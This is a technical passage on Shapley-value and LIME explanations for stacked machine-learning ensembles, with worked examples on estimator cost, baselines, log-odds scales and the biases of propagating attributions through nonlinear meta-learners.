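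The choice of background rows adds an error that more passes cannot reduce. If a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.10 across possible background rows, an average over 200 random rows has a standard error of about 0.007 as an estimate of the population average. The R function *permshap*, which uses 200 rows by default, computes exact values for up to eight features. With more features, it samples until the estimates are precise enough and reports their standard errors. In both cases, the results are exact or precise only for the selected rows.

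### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values by regression. It draws random subsets $S$ of the features, computes $v(S)$ for each, and fits a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present. The coefficients are the attributions. With all subsets included, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Big(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

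over every subset except the empty and the full one, while requiring the $\phi_j$ to add up to $F(x) - v(\emptyset)$. The minimum is exactly the Shapley value. For the product of two features, each feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the fit minimises $\phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$. The answer is again $1/2$ each.

In practice, the method fits the line to a sample of subsets. If $v$ were linear, any sample with enough different subsets would give the exact answer. Interactions between features make $v$ nonlinear, so the coefficients depend on which subsets the sample contains. Drawing each subset together with its complement reduces the resulting error. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with this paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of features.

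Mayer and Wüthrich compared the paired versions of both methods on a function of ten features. The permutation estimator had the smaller error per sample, but each of its samples required 20 values of $v$, compared with two for KernelSHAP. After adjusting for this, they preferred KernelSHAP when running the model takes up most of the computation, as it usually does with a stack.

### LIME

LIME also fits a linear model, but its coefficients describe how the stack's output changes around the instance $x$. It generates random neighbours $z$ of $x$, runs the stack on each, and weights them by closeness to $x$, for example with $\exp(-\lVert z-x\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$. It then fits the linear model to the weighted outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of features small.

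A linear model fitted to an instance's neighbours has no baseline, and its coefficients need not add up to a difference between two predictions. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, neighbours spread evenly around the instance give each feature a slope of 1, while the Shapley attributions against $(0,0)$ are $1/2$ each. Both answers are correct, but a slope is the effect of a small change from the current value, while a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

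LIME samples neighbours at random, so a new draw can change both the coefficients and which features the penalty keeps. Using more neighbours reduces this sampling error but does not show which width $\sigma$ to use. In a stack made only of decision trees, a very small $\sigma$ puts nearly all the weight on neighbours with the same prediction as $x$, so the slopes are close to zero. A large $\sigma$ averages over regions where the stack behaves differently.

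### The shortcut of explaining one base learner

Applied papers commonly take the shortcut of explaining only the strongest base learner, often a boosted-tree model for which TreeSHAP is fast and exact. Pratama and Tseng object that these attributions describe a model that does not make the decision.

Explaining a base learner instead of the whole stack can reverse the sign of an attribution. Let $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2 = x_1 + 3x_2$, and let the meta-learner compute $2f_1 - f_2$. The stack is then $F = x_1 - x_2$. Between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the instance $(1,1)$, the second feature raises the output of both base learners but lowers the output of the stack. Explaining either base learner would give the wrong direction for this feature, and checking that the two agree would not reveal the error. This reversal requires a negative weight. With non-negative weights, a sign shared by all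 base learners carries over to the weighted sum, but an attribution taken from a base learner can still have the wrong size.

Readers can detect the shortcut by summing the attributions. Those for base learner $k$ add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(b)$, which usually differs from the change in the stack's output.

The shortcut distorts broad rankings of features less than it distorts individual explanations. In the credit stack, the base learners ranked features by average importance in fairly similar orders, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.78 (1 means identical order). But a refused applicant needs the attribution for one prediction, and models with similar average rankings may still treat that applicant differently.

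### What one explanation costs

The credit stack gives a realistic estimate of the computation needed, with 17 features, 200 background rows, and five base learners, each an average of five fold models. The ten forward-and-backward passes are an assumption. Each forward pass goes through 18 feature subsets, from none to all 17 features. The backward pass adds 16 more, because it shares the empty and full subsets with the forward pass.

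| Quantity | Calculation | Per explained instance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature subsets | 34 × 10 | 340 |
| Stack evaluations | 340 × 200 | 68,000 |
| Base-learner calls | 68,000 × 5 | 340,000 |
| Fold-model calls | 340,000 × 5 | 1,700,000 |

The count in SHAP's documentation includes the end points in both directions, which gives 72,000 stack evaluations. The true number can be lower because the software skips an evaluation when a feature has the same value in the instance and the background row, which often happens with yes-or-no columns. Explaining 100 applicants would take up to 170 million fold-model calls. Exact values would require all 131,072 subsets, or 26 million stack evaluations per applicant.

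Refitting each base learner once on all the training data, instead of keeping five fold models, divides the number of model calls by five. Moving the encoding inside the function reduces the number of features to 11 and the number of stack evaluations to 44,000.

The same 68,000 evaluations can also give a more accurate estimate. The calculation above applies each random order to all 200 background rows, so it samples only ten orders. Drawing ten separate orders for each row would sample 2,000 orders with the same number of evaluations. In the three-feature product, this would reduce the standard error from 0.07 to about 0.005.

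### Faster estimators

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 need fewer evaluations. Many use a symmetry of the Shapley value: reversing an order of the features swaps those before $j$ with those after it. If $v$ had the same value for every subset and its complement, the change credited to $j$ in one order would cancel the change in the reverse order, and every attribution would be zero. The attributions therefore depend only on the part of $v$ given by half the difference between $v(S)$ and the value of the complement, and an estimator can omit the rest.

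Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) used this to build OddSHAP in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. OddSHAP samples subsets in complementary pairs, fits boosted trees to find the most important interactions, and then runs a regression on only those interactions and the single features. They tested it on eight explanation tasks with 14 to 101 features, using about 100 values of $v$ per feature. Its mean squared error was at least nine times smaller than permutation sampling's on every task, and about 10,000 times smaller on one housing data set. The tabular tasks all explained boosted-tree models, which probably favours a method that uses boosted trees to find interactions.

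Another approach uses the results so far to choose each new subset. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this with a statistical model of $v$ that includes uncertainty estimates, but one run with 2,048 subsets could take 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure 233 to 1,634 times faster with similar overall accuracy. Across tasks with 13 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 subsets, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as about half the evaluations. Other methods beat it on some tasks with 20 features or fewer, a range that includes the credit stack.

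Choosing subsets also takes time, so ShapleyOG is worthwhile only when computing $v(S)$ takes about a tenth of a second or more. In the credit stack, each $v(S)$ requires 5,000 fold-model predictions, which take a tenth of a second at 20 microseconds each. When each value took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP was faster for the same accuracy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extends the use of tree models to estimating interactions and corrects for the trees' errors.

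None of these benchmarks included a stacked ensemble. The methods work on a stack without modification because they need only values of $v$, but the size of the gain depends on how strongly the features interact in that stack.

### Unfamiliar combinations of base-learner outputs

All these methods query the stack on inputs that mix values from different sources, and some of those inputs are impossible. The credit data include income, loan amount, and the loan as a share of income. Suppose the applicant earns $100,000 and wants to borrow $10,000, and a background person earns $40,000 and wants to borrow $20,000. An input with the applicant's income and loan amount but the background person's share has a $10,000 loan listed as half of a $100,000 income.

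A single model may also respond oddly to such an input, but in a stack the base learners may disagree sharply about it. One might rely mostly on the share and predict a high risk, while another relies on income and amount and predicts a low one. The meta-learner was fitted to predictions for real applicants, for whom good base learners tend to agree. It has had little or no training data with such a large disagreement, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

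How much this matters depends on the meta-learner. A weighted average with non-negative weights always stays between the lowest and highest base-learner output. With weights of 3 and −2, two estimates of 0.3 combine to 0.3, but 0.4 and 0.2 combine to 0.8. A neural meta-learner's output can change even more abruptly. Two stacks with almost identical predictions for real applicants could therefore have quite different attributions, each correct for its own stack.

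This argument has no direct evidence yet. Pratama and Tseng note that SHAP and LIME query unrealistic inputs, and that their base learners' outputs were strongly correlated in training, but they did not measure how much the learners disagreed on the queries. A test would require almost no extra work, because every query already computes the base learners' outputs. An analyst could save them and count how often the gap between the highest and lowest exceeds, say, the 99th percentile of the gaps in the meta-learner's training table.

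Two changes to the sampling may help. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing background rows from people similar to the applicant, which could make the mixtures more realistic but also changes the comparison that the attribution describes. The SHAP tutorial *Permutation explainer* demonstrates an option to switch related features together as a group. Switching income, amount and share together would remove the impossible loan in the example.

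### Which base learner carried the effect

An end-to-end attribution does not show how a feature's effect passes through the stack to the output. Suppose a feature raises one base learner's estimate by ten percentage points and lowers another's by ten, and the meta-learner averages them. The feature's attribution is zero, the same as for a feature that no model uses. That is correct for the stack's output, but an analyst looking for a faulty base learner would miss the disagreement.

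Research on language-model pipelines has tended to credit the components instead of the inputs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies three agents that solve separate parts of a medical task before another step combines their outputs. Its reference attribution gives each agent a Shapley value based on the scores that different subsets of agents achieve. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats a language-model agent as a black box and estimates Shapley values for its tools. These attributions can identify a useful agent or tool, but not the part of the user's input that led to the answer.

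Each evaluation of the stack $F$ already produces every base learner's output $f_k$, so saving those outputs lets us estimate the feature attributions of all the base learners without running any model again. In the example above, these attributions would show the two opposite effects of ten points. When the meta-learner is a weighted sum, adding the base learners' attributions with the same weights gives exactly the permutation estimate for the stack, including its sampling error.

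## Adding up the base learners' attributions

When the meta-learner is a weighted sum, an analyst can explain each base learner separately with the fastest method that works for it, such as TreeSHAP for boosted trees, then weight the attributions by the meta-learner's weights and add them. If the base learners' attributions are exact, the sum is exact too.

Let $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$, and let $v_k(S)$ be the value function of base learner $k$. Then

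$$v_F(S) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k\, v_k(S),$$

$$\phi_j(F) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_\pi \left[v_F(S_\pi^j \cup \{j\}) - v_F(S_\pi^j)\right] = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_j(f_k).$$

The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second follows from substituting the first into the Shapley formula, where the constant $w_0$ cancels. If a base learner is the average of several fold models, its attributions are the averages of the fold models' attributions.

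The identity requires every base learner to have the same baseline and the same kind of value function. It also requires the attributions to be computed on an output scale on which $g$ is linear. Common software defaults can violate both requirements.

### One baseline for every base learner

The tree explainer in SHAP uses the interventional value function if the analyst supplies background rows. Otherwise, it defaults to a path-dependent method, which follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. The resulting attributions depend on the tree's structure as well as on the function it computes.

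Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. Trees A and B both output 1 when both features are 1, and 0 otherwise, but A tests $x_1$ first and B tests $x_2$ first. At the instance $(1,1)$ with only $x_1$ present, tree A takes the branch for $x_1 = 1$, where 90% of the training rows also have $x_2 = 1$, so its value is 0.9. Tree B first tests $x_2$, which is absent and equals 1 in half of the training rows, so its value is 0.5. With only $x_2$ present, the values swap. With neither present, both trees give 0.45.

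| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
| Tree B | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| A minus B | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

If the meta-learner subtracts B from A, the stack's output is always zero, yet the features get attributions of 0.4 and −0.4. These correctly sum to zero, so checking the total does not reveal the error. If both trees use the same representative background rows, each feature gets 0.275 in each tree, and subtracting gives zero for both features. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows.

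Sampling methods also benefit from using the same randomly drawn feature orders and background rows for every base learner, which lets shared errors cancel. If two base learners' attributions instead have independent sampling errors of the same size, the weights 2 and −1 make the combined error $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combined error is never larger than the largest individual error.

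### Log-odds and probabilities

A logistic meta-learner is linear only before it applies the logistic curve. In scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier*, the stacking tool of a widely used Python library, the default meta-learner is a logistic regression, and it usually takes the base learners' predicted probabilities $p_k$. The stack therefore computes

$$\eta = w_0 + \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad F = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}.$$

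Weighting the base learners' attributions by $w_k$ and adding them gives exact attributions for the log-odds $\eta$, but not for the probability $F$. No fixed rate converts log-odds attributions into probability attributions, because the effect of a change in log-odds depends on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds can raise a default risk from 5% to 28%, or from 27% to 73%.

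A feature can appear to matter on one scale but not on the other. Suppose the meta-learner uses a single base learner, with $\eta = -6 + 10p$, and the base learner's output depends on two features as follows.

| Features at the applicant's values | $p$ | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.2 | −4 | 0.018 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.7 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0.5 | −1 | 0.269 |

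Switching $x_1$ first raises the log-odds by 2, and switching it second lowers them by 2, so its average attribution is 0. On the probability scale, the same two switches raise the output by 0.016 and lower it by 0.462, so its average attribution is −0.22. An applicant who reads the log-odds attributions as if they were probabilities would conclude that $x_1$ made no difference, although it lowered the predicted risk by 22 percentage points. Multiplying all the log-odds attributions by one factor, so that they add up to the change in probability, would still leave $x_1$ at zero.

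The base learners' attributions must also be on the scale that the meta-learner takes as input. By default, SHAP explains XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers in log-odds and scikit-learn's random forests in probabilities. Applying the meta-learner's weights to these default attributions mixes the two units. A boosted-tree model whose output rises from 27% to 73% contributes 2 in log-odds but 0.46 in probability, so the mixed sum overstates its contribution more than fourfold. Comparing the total with the change in the stack's log-odds would usually reveal this mistake. SHAP can explain boosted trees in probabilities, but only with the interventional value function.

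scikit-learn can also pass the original features to the meta-learner. If the logistic regression gives feature $j$ a coefficient $a_j$, the direct effect is one more term in the sum:

$$\phi_j(\eta) = a_j(x_j - b_j) + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_j(f_k).$$

### Super Learner and SuperSurv

The Super Learner method often avoids the log-odds problem by averaging predictions directly. Its R package, documented in *Super Learner Prediction* (Polley, LeDell and colleagues, 2025), by default fits non-negative weights by least squares and scales them to sum to one. It does this for yes-or-no outcomes too, so the stack's probability is a weighted average of the base learners' probabilities, and the attributions add up in percentage points. One alternative setting fits the weights on the logistic scale, in which case the attributions add up exactly only in log-odds.

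In one of the manual's examples, the weights vary a lot. The example uses 200 simulated rows with ten features and fits the stack ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the rows. The weight on one base learner, a generalized additive model (a sum of smooth functions of single features), ranges from 0.11 to 0.56. Another base learner ignores the features and always predicts the average outcome, and its weight ranges from 0.26 to 0.68. Its attributions are all zero, so any weight on it leaves less for the learners that use the features. The weighted sum is exact for each of the ten stacks, but the same applicant could get quite different attributions across the stacks.

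SuperSurv applies the same approach to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. According to its manual, Lyu's *A Unified Framework for Machine Learning Ensembles in Survival Analysis* (2026), each base learner predicts a patient's probability of surviving to each of several times, and the stack takes a weighted average of these predictions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. SuperSurv's tutorial *Interpreting the Black Box with SHAP & survex* explains the stack by computing Shapley values for every base learner in use and combining them using the meta-learner's weights. It demonstrates this on breast-cancer data with nine features, using two standard statistical models and, if it is installed, a random survival forest. The function receives 50 patients to explain and a single background set of 100 training patients, which meets the condition of a common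 baseline.

The function explains one overall risk score per patient. For survival data, the weighted sum is exact for the probability of surviving to a fixed time. It is also exact for the expected survival time up to a fixed limit, because that expected time is a sum over the survival curve. It is not exact for a score that is nonlinear in the survival probabilities, such as the logarithm of the cumulative hazard. For explanations at each time point, SuperSurv passes the fitted stack to a separate package, survex. The function runs 20 simulations by default, so its results contain sampling error. Its `only_best` option explains only the base learner with the highest weight, which is the shortcut Pratama and Tseng object to.

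### When base learners cancel

The signs of the weights matter as well as their sizes. Let $f_1(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2(x) = x_1$, and let the meta-learner compute $g(z) = z_1 - z_2$. Between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the instance $(1,1)$, the first base learner's output rises from 0 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 1. The meta-learner's attributions are therefore 2 for the first base learner and −1 for the second. But the stack is $F(x) = x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect on it because its contributions through the two base learners, 1 and −1, cancel.

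| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions for $f_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attributions for $f_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed sum, with weights 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The signed sum gives the right answer. Averaging the base learners' attributions, or adding them using the absolute values of the weights, would make $x_1$ look at least as important as $x_2$. This kind of cancellation can occur in fitted stacks whenever the meta-learner allows negative weights, as ordinary linear or logistic regression does.

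### Three joining methods for taxi trips

*An Explainable Stacked Ensemble Model for Static Route-Free Estimation* (Schleibaum, Müller and Sester, 2022) describes a stack that predicts the duration of a taxi trip before a route is chosen. The base learners are a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, and the meta-learner is a smaller neural network. The features include the start and end points, the time, the temperature and the straight-line distance. To show what each base learner contributes, the researchers explained the two levels separately, with SHAP and with LIME, and tried three ways of combining the results.

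The first method shows both levels together. Each trip has one set of feature attributions per base learner, and the plots draw a base learner's line thicker when it has more influence on the meta-learner. This loses no information, and an analyst can see, for example, when two base learners disagree about the effect of distance. Schleibaum and colleagues used it to confirm that the meta-learner drew on all three base learners. The plots become hard to read when they cover many trips or many models.

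The second method reduces the two levels to one number per feature. It scales the meta-learner's attributions so that they sum to one for each trip, which gives every base learner a share $s_k$, and then takes the dot product

$$J_j = \sum_k s_k\,\phi_j(f_k).$$

In the cancellation example, the shares are 2 and −1, which already sum to one. The dot product gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0 = 2$. These attributions total 3, although the stack's output rose by only 1. A third of the total goes to $x_1$, which has no effect on the output.

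The error comes from counting the size of each base learner's change twice. The first base learner has a credit of 2 because its output rose by 2, and its feature attributions also add up to 2. Dividing each base learner's credit by its change in output corrects this and gives the meta-learner's weights, $2/2 = 1$ and $-1/1 = -1$. Chen and colleagues build this division into their rule for nonlinear meta-learners. With a linear meta-learner, an analyst can use the weights directly, even when a base learner's output has not changed and the division would be by zero.

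The dot product is more accurate when the base learners agree. Suppose the stack is a plain average of two base learners, and that both estimate a trip at 300 seconds longer than the baseline trip. Each has a share of one half, and the dot product is exact. If they estimate 200 and 400 seconds instead, the shares are one third and two thirds, and the joined attributions total 333 seconds instead of 300. If one estimates 400 seconds longer and the other 200 seconds shorter, the shares are 2 and −1, and the joined attributions total 1,000 seconds, when the stack's estimate changed by only 100. In general, for non-negative weights that sum to one, the joined total is

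$$m + \frac{\sigma^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the change in the stack's output and $\sigma^2$ is the weighted variance of the base learners' changes. The method therefore does worst on trips for which the base learners disagree, or for which the stack's prediction is close to the baseline prediction.

The third method starts from the second and shifts influence between base learners. It uses the average share as a threshold, subtracts up to 0.5 from every share below it, stopping at zero, and adds the amount removed to the shares above it. With three base learners, the threshold is one third, so any positive share below it falls to zero. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 1, 0 and 0, and the joined attribution is that of the strongest base learner. Schleibaum and colleagues call this diversifying the contributions, but with these settings it concentrates them. The rule is unclear for negative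 shares, which are already below the floor of zero.

### How the joined attributions compared

The researchers used end-to-end attributions as a reference. They compared two kinds of trip in each of four scenarios: trips starting outside or inside the city centre, at night or in the rush hour, in low or high temperatures, and over short or long distances. They drew ten New York trips at random for each kind, 80 in all.

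The joined attributions broadly agreed in direction with the end-to-end ones. In the Shapley results, the contrasts the scenarios were designed to produce became slightly smaller but remained clear. The paper is inconsistent about how much the joined and end-to-end attributions differ. It reports that the Shapley values for the features that define the scenarios did not vary much, but its discussion describes an "unexpectedly high difference" between the dot product and the reference. Joining made the large attributions larger with LIME, but generally made attributions smaller with SHAP. The third method had the same effects, but they were slightly stronger.

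Schleibaum and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to correlated features, such as the latitude and longitude of the starting point. Correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear identity holds however strongly the features are correlated, and the dot product fails in the cancellation example without any assumption about correlation. The missing division is a more direct cause, but it probably does not explain the whole gap either, because with a weighted average as meta-learner it would make the totals too large, not too small.

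Scaling the shares to sum to one might explain the smaller Shapley values. If the meta-learner gives two base learners weights of 0.6 each and both estimates rise by 100 seconds, the stack's estimate rises by 120 seconds, but the joined attributions total only 100. The neural meta-learner could also amplify changes in its inputs. The end-to-end function also computed some features internally, such as map grid position from latitude and longitude, so the two methods could assign credit for location to different features.

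LIME is a separate case because its coefficients can be slopes instead of shares of a change. If a base learner's estimate rises by 20 seconds per kilometre, and the stack's estimate rises by 0.5 seconds for each second added to the base learner's, then the stack's estimate rises by 10 seconds per kilometre through that learner. Multiplying slopes requires no division, so the dot product is correct for a linear meta-learner that keeps its original slopes. The LIME fits must also use the same neighbours and weights, without a penalty that drops different features from different models.

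The researchers compared the attributions using plots, without measuring the gap numerically or testing which attributions better reflected what the stack computed. They acknowledge that explanations are hard to evaluate. A simple first check would be to add up each trip's joined Shapley values and compare the total with the change in the stack's prediction. The researchers also fitted a linear regression as a candidate meta-learner, for which the weighted sum would have been exact, but they explained only the most accurate candidate, the neural network.

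## Passing Shapley values back through a nonlinear meta-learner

A meta-learner made of boosted trees or a neural network has no fixed weights for adding up the base learners' attributions. G-DeepSHAP (Generalized DeepSHAP), Chen and colleagues' method for series of models, computes new weights for every comparison between an explained instance and a baseline. It is fast, and its attributions always add up to the correct total. However, it can divide that total among the features wrongly, sometimes badly, because a stack's Shapley values cannot in general be derived from those of its parts.

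### From the prediction back to the features

For one explained instance $x$ and one baseline $b$, the method has four steps.

1. Explain the meta-learner alone, treating the base learners' outputs as its input features. Each base learner $k$ gets a credit $c_k$, and the credits add up to $F(x) - F(b)$.
2. Divide each credit by the change in that base learner's output. The result is the multiplier $m_k = c_k / (f_k(x) - f_k(b))$. If the output did not change, set the multiplier to zero.
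3. Explain each base learner alone, with the same instance and baseline, to get its feature attributions $\phi_j(f_k)$.
4. Multiply each base learner's attributions by its multiplier and add the results:

$$\phi_j(F) = \sum_k m_k\,\phi_j(f_k).$$

Suppose a stack estimates default risk at 8% for a baseline person and 32% for an applicant. Between the two, a neural network's estimate rises by 20 percentage points and a boosted-tree model's by 10. The meta-learner's Shapley values credit 18 points to the network and 6 to the trees. Dividing each model's credit by the rise in its estimate gives multipliers of 0.9 and 0.6. If missed payments account for 15 of the network's 20 points and 4 of the trees' 10, they account for $0.9 \times 15 + 0.6 \times 4 = 15.9$ of the stack's 24 points.

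With a linear meta-learner, each multiplier is the weight $w_k$ and the method reduces to the weighted sum, but with a nonlinear one, the multipliers depend on the instance and the baseline. If the meta-learner also takes some original features as inputs, the credit for each one goes directly into that feature's total.

With several baselines, the method repeats all four steps for each one and averages the final attributions. The division has to come before the averaging. For example, suppose the only base learner is $f = x_1 + x_2$, the meta-learner squares its output, and the instance is $(1,1)$.

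| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0,0)$, multiplier 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Baseline $(1,0)$, multiplier 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Averaging credits, changes and attributions first | 1.17 | 2.33 | 3.5 |

The third row holds the exact Shapley values. The last row has the same total but divides it wrongly.

### The general recursion

The same procedure works for any number of levels. Let $h_1, \ldots, h_L$ be the levels from the bottom to the top, and let $f_i$ be the function computed by the first $i$ of them together. Chen and colleagues start at the top and work down:

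$$\psi^L = \hat\phi(h_L), \qquad \psi^i = \hat\phi(h_i)\,\Big(\psi^{i+1} \oslash \big(f_i(x) - f_i(b)\big)\Big), \quad i = L-1, \ldots, 1.$$

Here $\hat\phi(h_i)$ is a table of attributions for level $i$ alone, with a row for each input and a column for each output. The symbol $\oslash$ means entry-by-entry division, with zero as the result wherever the divisor is zero. In a two-level stack, $\psi^2$ is the list of credits $c_k$, and $\psi^1$ contains the attributions for the original features.

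Each model can have its own explanation method, so a stack that mixes trees and networks doesn't need a single fast method for the whole stack. Chen and colleagues use TreeSHAP with the interventional value function for trees, an exact formula for linear models and DeepLIFT for neural networks. DeepLIFT, an older method, is itself an approximation because it applies the same kind of division layer by layer inside a network.

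Passing the values back requires modest computation. A stack with two base learners and 100 baselines needs 300 single-model explanations per instance, each computed by a specialised algorithm. By comparison, with 22 features, ten forward-and-backward passes of the permutation estimator would run the whole stack up to 44,000 times.

An earlier method, DeepSHAP, applied DeepLIFT to neural networks with the average of the background data as its only baseline. To show the danger of a single baseline, Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions for three pictures of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels received little credit when the baseline was an all-black image, because they hardly differed from it, but a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. They found that 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent attributions.

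### Why the total is always right

Adding up the attributions of all the features for one baseline gives

$$\sum_j \phi_j(F) = \sum_k \frac{c_k}{f_k(x) - f_k(b)} \sum_j \phi_j(f_k) = \sum_k c_k = F(x) - F(b).$$

Each base learner's attributions add up to the change in its output. This total cancels the divisor, leaving the base learner's credit. The credits add up to the change in the stack's output. For deeper stacks, Chen and colleagues prove that the attributions at every level have the same total by repeating the argument one level at a time. An analyst can therefore see the credit of each base learner and each feature.

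The cancellation fails when a base learner's output has not changed, because the method then sets the multiplier to zero and discards any credit the learner had. The proof therefore requires that unchanged inputs receive no credit, but the theorem assumes only efficiency. A rule that split the total equally between two base learners would satisfy efficiency, but if one learner's output stayed the same, the method would discard half the total. Shapley values computed against a single baseline avoid this problem because an input that equals its baseline value never changes the output and so receives no credit.

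### Right totals, wrong shares

For example, suppose $F = (x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, where the base learners are $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$ and the meta-learner multiplies their outputs. The baseline is all zeros and the instance is all ones. At the meta-learner, each base learner receives a credit of $1/2$. Each base learner's output rises by 1 from the baseline to the instance, so its multiplier is also $1/2$. The credit for $x_1x_2$ is split equally between its two features, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive $1/4$ each and $x_3$ receives $1/2$.

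| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Propagated attributions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The stack's output changes only when the last of the three features switches. Each feature comes last in two of the six possible orders. Propagation treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a block, which excludes the two orders in which $x_3$ switches between them. In the remaining four orders, $x_3$ comes last twice, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ come last once each.

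Grouping the same function as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ would give $1/2$ to $x_1$ and $1/4$ to each of the others. The two stacks have the same output for every input, so their exact Shapley values are the same. Their propagated attributions differ because propagation depends on how the designer split the calculation into models.

A different error appears with $F = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, where the single base learner computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the meta-learner replaces negative values with zero. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ leaves the base learner's output at zero, so its multiplier is zero and both features get zero. The exact Shapley values are $1/2$ and $-1/2$, because switching $x_1$ first raises the output to 1 and switching $x_2$ then returns it to 0, while in the other order the output stays at 0.

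Propagation is also unstable around this point.

| Instance | Exact $x_1$, $x_2$ | Propagated $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.99)$ | 0.505, −0.495 | 1, −0.99 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| $(0.99, 1)$ | 0.495, −0.495 | 0, 0 |

The exact Shapley values barely change, but the propagated ones drop from twice the correct size to zero. An analyst who saw only the zeros would conclude that neither feature mattered to this prediction.

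Tree meta-learners can produce much larger errors. Suppose the base learner is still $x_1 - x_2$, but the meta-learner outputs 1 if the result is above 0.005 and 0 otherwise. At the instance $(1, 0.99)$, the base learner's output rises by only 0.01, but the stack's output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is $1/0.01 = 100$, so the propagated attributions are 100 and −99, while the exact values are 1 and 0. Even in an average over 100 baselines, this single comparison would add 1 to the attribution for $x_1$ and subtract 0.99 from the one for $x_2$. This can happen whenever a base learner gives the applicant and a baseline person almost the same estimate for very different reasons, and a split in the meta-learner falls between the two estimates. Recording the multipliers and inspecting the largest would reveal the problem.

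Propagation can also credit a feature that has no effect on the stack. Let $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2 = x_1$, as in the earlier cancellation example, but let the meta-learner compute $|z_1 - z_2|$. The stack is then $|x_2|$, so $x_1$ should get no credit. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, $f_1$ rises from 0 to 2 and $f_2$ rises from 0 to 1. The meta-learner credits $f_1$ with 1 and $f_2$ with 0, which gives multipliers of $1/2$ and 0. Propagation therefore attributes $1/2$ to each feature, including $x_1$.

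The method calculates those credits by evaluating the meta-learner at the output pairs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. No mixture of instance and baseline features produces either pair, because $x_1$ affects both base learners. Explaining the meta-learner separately treats the base learners' outputs as if they could change independently, which is rarely true when base learners use the same features.

### When propagation is exact, and a partial repair

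Chen and colleagues prove that propagation gives exact Shapley values when every model in the series is linear. The proof cancels a division by the change in a base learner's output, so the result can fail when that change is zero. For example, suppose one base learner computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the meta-learner passes it on unchanged. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. The weighted sum gives these values, but the zero-division rule gives 0 and 0.

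Chen and colleagues describe the division as a coarse approximation to the Shapley value when a nonlinear function is applied to a weighted sum. It treats all the inputs as one group, calculates the group's effect exactly and splits it among them in proportion to their contributions to the sum. DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, that uses two groups, one for positive contributions and one for negative. In the $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ example, each group contains one feature, so RevealCancel gives the exact Shapley values, $1/2$ and $-1/2$. More groups would give better approximations, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

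The final level can also be a fixed formula, such as the logistic curve that turns log-odds into a probability. Chen and colleagues treat the curve this way to convert log-odds attributions to probabilities. For each baseline, this multiplies every attribution by the same factor. This kind of rescaling wrongly left $x_1$ at zero in the earlier default-risk example.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that G-DeepSHAP is biased and describe the bias as a trade-off for speed. Using more baselines reduces the error from sampling them, but no amount of computation removes the bias. They also acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to satisfy axioms such as implementation invariance, which requires two models with the same outputs to get the same attributions. The regrouped product is an example where the method violates this axiom.

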